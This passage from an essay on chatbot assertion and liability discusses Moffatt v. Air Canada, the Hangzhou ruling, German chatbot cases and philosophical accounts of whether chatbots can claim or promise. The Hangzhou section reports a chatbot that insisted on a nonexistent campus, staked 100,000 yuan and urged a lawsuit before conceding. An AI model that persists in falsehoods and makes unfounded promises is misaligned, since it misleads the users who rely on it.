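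Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it had made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The airline pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page, but it didn't explain why a customer should trust that page more than the chatbot, or check one part of the site against another. Rivers awarded $650.88, his figure for the difference between the fares Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fares. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

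In scorecard terms, Rivers counted both sentences as the airline's commitments. They were incompatible, so the airline was entitled to neither, and it couldn't win just by saying that it had meant the one on the linked page. He didn't ask, or need to ask, whether the chatbot had made a claim of its own. His question also differed slightly from Ana's. If the airline had taken reasonable care, it would have owed Moffatt nothing even though the chatbot's sentence was false, whereas a guide who gives the wrong hours has to take the claim back however careful he was.

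The decision carries little legal weight. The law firm Deneys notes that the tribunal's decisions don't set precedents, and in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for lawyers, Hedley (2024) called the problem "only rather superficially analyzed." We may not learn much about language models from the decision either. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the airline didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so an employee may have written the sentence in advance.

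### Speaking through a machine

Some philosophers think that a company speaks through its chatbot much as it speaks through its website. In *Chatting with Bots*, Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne trace this idea to Philip Nickel, who illustrated it in 2013 with the example of a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The father is answerable for the request his daughter makes. Nickel thought it "absurd" to hold a computer accountable for a promise or an assertion, and held that the responsibility lies with people or companies, or else with nobody. In 2022 Green and Michel similarly proposed that the machine performs speech acts on behalf of its makers. One of their examples is a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. The driver owes the fine to the department, and if the fine is wrong, the department has to withdraw it.

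This account fits Air Canada's chatbot well. The airline put it on its website to talk to customers about the airline's own fares, and nobody else could speak for the airline on that subject. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) concludes that AI agents are legally agents of whoever deploys them. If a company's human agent signs a contract in its name, the contract binds the company, and the essay argues that companies shouldn't escape that responsibility by using software for the same work.

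In *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, Schlangen argues that the organisation that deploys a system should answer for its choice of words, because a user who disagrees with that choice needs somebody to disagree with, and the system can't fill that role. He adds that every use of a word implies a claim that this is how one ought to use it. An operator who takes on the system's commitments takes on these claims too, including the ones implied by its slurs. Schlangen counts this as a reason not to deploy systems that tend to reproduce such language.

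It is hard to say who is speaking when a general-purpose model tells a user that a museum is open on Mondays. The developer has probably never heard of the museum and wouldn't vouch for its hours. Similarly, if a father sends his daughter to buy flour and she tells the shopkeeper that the shop's roof is on fire, her father hasn't said anything about the roof.

Williams and Bayne also discuss an objection from Butlin and Viebahn, who distinguish two ways of speaking for someone else. When an actor reads out a company's statement, only the company makes the claim. A press officer who answers questions in his own words makes claims himself, at least about what the company thinks, and reporters can blame him if he gets it wrong. If the chatbot is like the actor, the proxy account makes it no more of a speaker than a talking clock. If it is like the press officer, it must be able to make claims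 of its own, which the account was meant to avoid saying.

However, a company can be bound by more than it meant to say. Under the legal doctrine of *apparent authority*, a shop may have to honour a clerk's unauthorized offer if the shop's own conduct made it reasonable to think he could make it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, in the Syracuse Journal of Science & Technology Law, examines whether this should apply to a business whose customer-service chatbot gave a customer a code for 80 per cent off. The chatbot had no authority to give discounts, and the ordering system rejected the code. The customer paid a deposit anyway and typed the code into the comments, but the owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order. Apparent authority would extend the proxy account to some sentences that nobody at the company approved. It wouldn't extend it to the museum, because the developer has done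 nothing to suggest that it speaks for museums.

### Why not the chatbot itself?

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, explain why they think the chatbot itself makes no claim. To be capable of assertion, they argue, a thing has to produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and the agents it deals with have to be able to sanction it. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement. Developers can train it further to give correct answers, and then it may pass. But it still can't be sanctioned, because a sanction, as they understand it, requires three things:

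1. Others keep track of the speaker's credibility.
2. The speaker is sensitive to their doing so.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Chatbots meet the first condition, since Ana can keep track of how often the model is right and whether it contradicts itself. Some may meet the second, because developers adjust models in response to people's ratings. Current chatbots fail the third, in Butlin and Viebahn's view, because they have no interests, so nothing can be good or bad for them. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or at least care about some feature of itself or its surroundings, to have interests.

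They use a thermometer with a feedback button to show why the third condition is needed. Anyone who notices a wrong reading can press the button, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy and it responds to their feedback, but nobody would say that pressing the button punishes it.

Butlin and Viebahn could accept that a sanction may consist only of a lost permission, like the villagers' festival ban, but add that the ban is a penalty only for someone who has something to lose by missing the festival. This condition is plausible for villagers but harder to apply to companies. Air Canada isn't conscious and doesn't care about anything in the way its staff do, yet people hold it to its statements. If losing credibility is bad for the airline because its owners lose money, then a model's loss of credibility is bad for the developer's owners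 too. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that the sanction then falls on the developer and not the model. But then the developer has the stake in what the model tells Ana, although the developer never said anything about museums.

The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* makes a related point from the listener's side. Its author wants anyone who publicly asserts something to stake some reputation on it. A guide who is wrong about Mondays loses a little of Ana's trust. She can trust the model less too, but it has staked no reputation on its answer.

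### Half an assertion, or a game

Williams and Bayne think we should expect this mixed result. A toddler who answers "Zoo!" when her mother asks what she did today hasn't quite asserted that she went to the zoo, but she is doing more than making a noise. They call this *proto-assertion* and think that chatbots do something similar, though with different strengths and weaknesses. On their view, a chatbot partly understands many words, has internal states that work somewhat like beliefs, responds to correction to some extent, and switches between stating facts, asking questions and telling stories. The thermometer with the button responds to correction in its way but has none of the other features. If an engineer added them one by one, it would become less obvious that the thermometer wasn't asserting anything.

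The account is strongest in explaining why people disagree about whether chatbots assert things. Neri Marsili reached a similar result with a different argument in the talk *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, which compares several theories of assertion and argues that chatbots' sentences satisfy them to different degrees. But a theory of degrees doesn't settle who has to answer for the sentence. Green and Michel doubt that anyone can partly promise or partly assert something, and refunds give some reason to agree, since a passenger either has a claim on somebody or doesn't. When a toddler says "Zoo!", a parent is usually there to confirm it, and few people would act on it otherwise. But people do act on what chatbots tell them, with nobody there to confirm it.

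Mallory (2023) describes conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe in which the user treats the chatbot as a character who can make claims. This make-believe can be serious and useful. Someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot is pretending that Italy is a boot, but she is also saying something true about where the town is. In the same way, a user could learn the museum's hours by pretending that someone is telling her. The account works best for role-play. If a user asks a chatbot to be Napoleon and then complains that he has contradicted himself about Waterloo, the complaint is part of the make-believe.

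Moffatt and the airline weren't playing a game with each other. A defender of Mallory could say that Moffatt only pretended the chatbot was a speaker, but really did rely on the airline to keep the make-believe accurate. That is reasonable, but then the airline's responsibility for its website explains the refund, and the make-believe adds nothing. Mallory also finds no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator except that the chatbot is a better prop. Williams and Bayne object that chatbots really are closer to being speakers. Mallory would also have to say that Ana is pretending when she puts off buying a train ticket until the model has settled which of its claims it stands by.

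### The promise of 100,000 yuan

In June 2025 a Chinese user surnamed Liang asked an AI system about a university. It described a campus that didn't exist, and when Liang objected, it insisted the campus was real. According to City News Service, it then told him it would pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and advised him to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. It admitted the mistake only after he produced official admissions documents. Liang took its advice and sued the developer for 9,999 yuan.

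The court dismissed his claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed. It held that an AI system has no capacity for civil rights and so can't declare an intention that the law recognizes. The law firm Gowling WLG explains that the promise wasn't the developer's either, since under Chinese law an AI system can't act as anyone's agent or representative. The court treated the false information about the campus as a separate matter. According to CADE's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors*, a user seeking compensation for such information has to show that the developer was at fault and that the user suffered concrete damage.

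The chatbot had produced a fully explicit promise, and the user treated it as binding, but it bound nobody. This is the strongest case against the idea that somebody must always be answerable for a machine's output, but it doesn't show that the court was wrong. If the girl in the shop promised the shopkeeper her father's car, her father wouldn't have to hand it over, and the shopkeeper would be foolish to expect it. The customer with the 80 per cent code had a slightly better claim, because shops do give discounts.

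Some philosophers would say that there was no promise to keep. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that language models can't learn causal relations, that understanding other minds requires a causal theory of them, and that something without such a theory can't perform speech acts. Even if every step is right, the argument shows only that the chatbot promised nothing, and Liang would still want to know whom he could complain to.

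### Löhr's dilemma

Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that the lack of an answerable person is a deeper problem than it looks. The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias, who in 2004 imagined a lift that learns from traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. He misses a meeting and loses a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted what the lift would learn, so blaming it seems unfair, and there is no one else to blame.

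Critics say that such cases are accidents. Löhr thinks this reply fails for chatbots, because their output looks like claims and promises, which are owed to somebody. A man who promises to mow your lawn answers to you in particular, whereas a drunk driver answers to the whole community. When a chatbot's promise to a user fails, we look for someone who owes that user something.

Löhr accepts that today's simpler voice assistants speak for their companies. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and gets socks, Amazon owes her an apology. But he imagines a successor that learns from each household and is sold with a manual warning that it will make mistakes for about a year. This assistant says that the sun is shining when it isn't. The owner asks it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. It promises to buy a new product as soon as it goes on sale, and forgets. When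 the owner complains, Amazon's technicians can check only whether the program is working as designed, and it is, because learning from mistakes is part of the design. Löhr concludes that Amazon doesn't owe the owner an apology for the cold food, and that responsibility for what the chatbot says appears to fall on the chatbot.

This leads Löhr to a dilemma. If the chatbot can't be responsible, then it hasn't claimed or promised anything, and we have no words for what it does. If it has claimed or promised something, we have to widen the notion of responsibility to cover chatbots. Löhr prefers to widen the notion.

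The first option is easier to accept than he suggests, because people already use such words without attributing commitments. We say that a timetable "tells" us when the train leaves and that Hamlet "promises" to remember his father's ghost, and nobody expects the timetable or the actor to answer for it. Ben can talk about the chatbot this way too. In a long conversation where the chatbot defends a claim, gives it up and explains why, he will find it clumsy to keep saying "it produced the kind of sentence people use to withdraw a claim". But the convenience of saying "it withdrew the claim" doesn't show that this is true.

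The manual also matters more than Löhr allows. A company that warns buyers to expect a year of mistakes has told them how little it will vouch for. An owner who still trusts the machine with a dinner party in the first month has taken a risk, and sometimes nobody is to blame when a risk turns out badly. Löhr replies that the chatbot did *say* it would turn on the oven, but that reply depends on whether the chatbot said anything in the sense that matters.

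Löhr's preferred option depends on what the chatbot would be responsible for. The chatbot can't pay for the dinner, and if Butlin and Viebahn are right, it can't suffer for the mistake either. It might still owe the user a reason, a correction and an apology, which is roughly what Ana wants from the model. If the wider notion includes only these, it is quite modest and closes only the part of the gap that concerns explanations. It would not cover the money Liang wanted, for example.

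### Laws and courts after Moffatt

On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, held a company responsible for false statements made by its chatbot. The company runs a cosmetic medical practice, and the chatbot had told people that the two doctors behind the company were "specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery," which they were not. A consumer association sued to stop the statements. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that the company denied responsibility. The court said the company would be responsible even if it had given the chatbot only correct data. The ruling isn't final, because the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

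DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that this ruling and Moffatt's case may be part of a trend towards holding companies strictly liable (liable without fault) for what their own chatbots say on their websites. Strict liability fits the German ruling better than the Canadian one, since Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care. It also brings the German ruling closer to the idea of a commitment, because the company has to stop making the claim, like a guide who got the hours wrong through no fault of his own.

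A Hamburg court went further in another respect. According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), the court held operators liable for publicly accessible false statements by their chatbots. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had falsely claimed that a German association received government money. The court didn't require the operator to have a special interest in the subject, because Grok talks about everything. Unlike a chatbot telling Ana about the museum, Grok hadn't made its claim to the association. The association could complain without having been promised anything, as a factory's neighbour can complain about its smoke.

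DLA Piper had found no similar decided case in the United States, but California passed a statute, AB 316, in 2025. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system that the defendant "developed, modified, or used," the statute bars the defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still offer evidence about whether the system caused the harm, whether the harm was foreseeable, and how fault should be divided.

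### Can both be bound?

If Ana persuades people that models have commitments, companies may be glad to agree, because they could then try to shift responsibility onto their chatbots. Air Canada's defence, as Rivers understood it, was that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

But the defence doesn't follow from Ana's view. If an airline clerk had told Moffatt the same thing at a ticket desk, the clerk would have owed Moffatt an apology, and the airline would still have been answerable for the statement. Air Canada's argument covered all its representatives, so it would have been just as remarkable if the chatbot had been a person. On the scorecard, C_Moffatt(chatbot) and C_Moffatt(airline) are separate sets, and adding a claim to one doesn't remove it from the other.

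Damages, however, can be divided among the parties at fault. Suppose a legislature allowed courts to count a chatbot as one of those parties, and a court found that bad advice had cost a customer $1,000 and that the chatbot was 40 per cent at fault. If each party pays only its own share, the company pays $600 and the customer loses the other $400, because the chatbot has no money. If the law lets her collect the whole sum from any party at fault, she can recover the full $1,000 from the company. A legislature that gave models legal standing, as Leibo and colleagues propose for agents without owners, would therefore let companies pay less in damages unless it chose the second rule or required the agents to hold money.

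People may also divide blame as if there were only so much of it. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the user less once the story included a careless developer. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, call an arrangement that lets people escape responsibility this way an *ethics sink*. They focus on government offices, where officials follow rules, accept limits on their discretion and answer to superiors who answer to elected politicians. Each link in this chain depends on people who respond to penalties because they want to keep their jobs or stay out of prison. Software of disputed moral status can break the chain if everyone in the office blames it. Schmitz and Bryson argue that this is not inevitable and results from the design of the software and the office. They want clear lines of human accountability and staff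 who can check that the system works. If a benefits office tells a claimant that the chatbot turned her down, she should be able to find out which official can reverse the decision.

Denying that models have commitments can also protect a company. In Hangzhou, the developer avoided liability for the promise partly because the court held that an AI system can't make one, while Air Canada tried to avoid liability by arguing that its chatbot was responsible for itself. The courts decided both cases by a rule about when a company answers for what its machine says, and they can apply such a rule whether or not the machine is committed to anything. Ana could therefore ask the model which of its claims about Mondays it stands by and still claim the price of her train ticket from the company. The company might not have to pay, though, since she would be relying on a general-purpose chatbot for the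 hours of a museum the company doesn't run.
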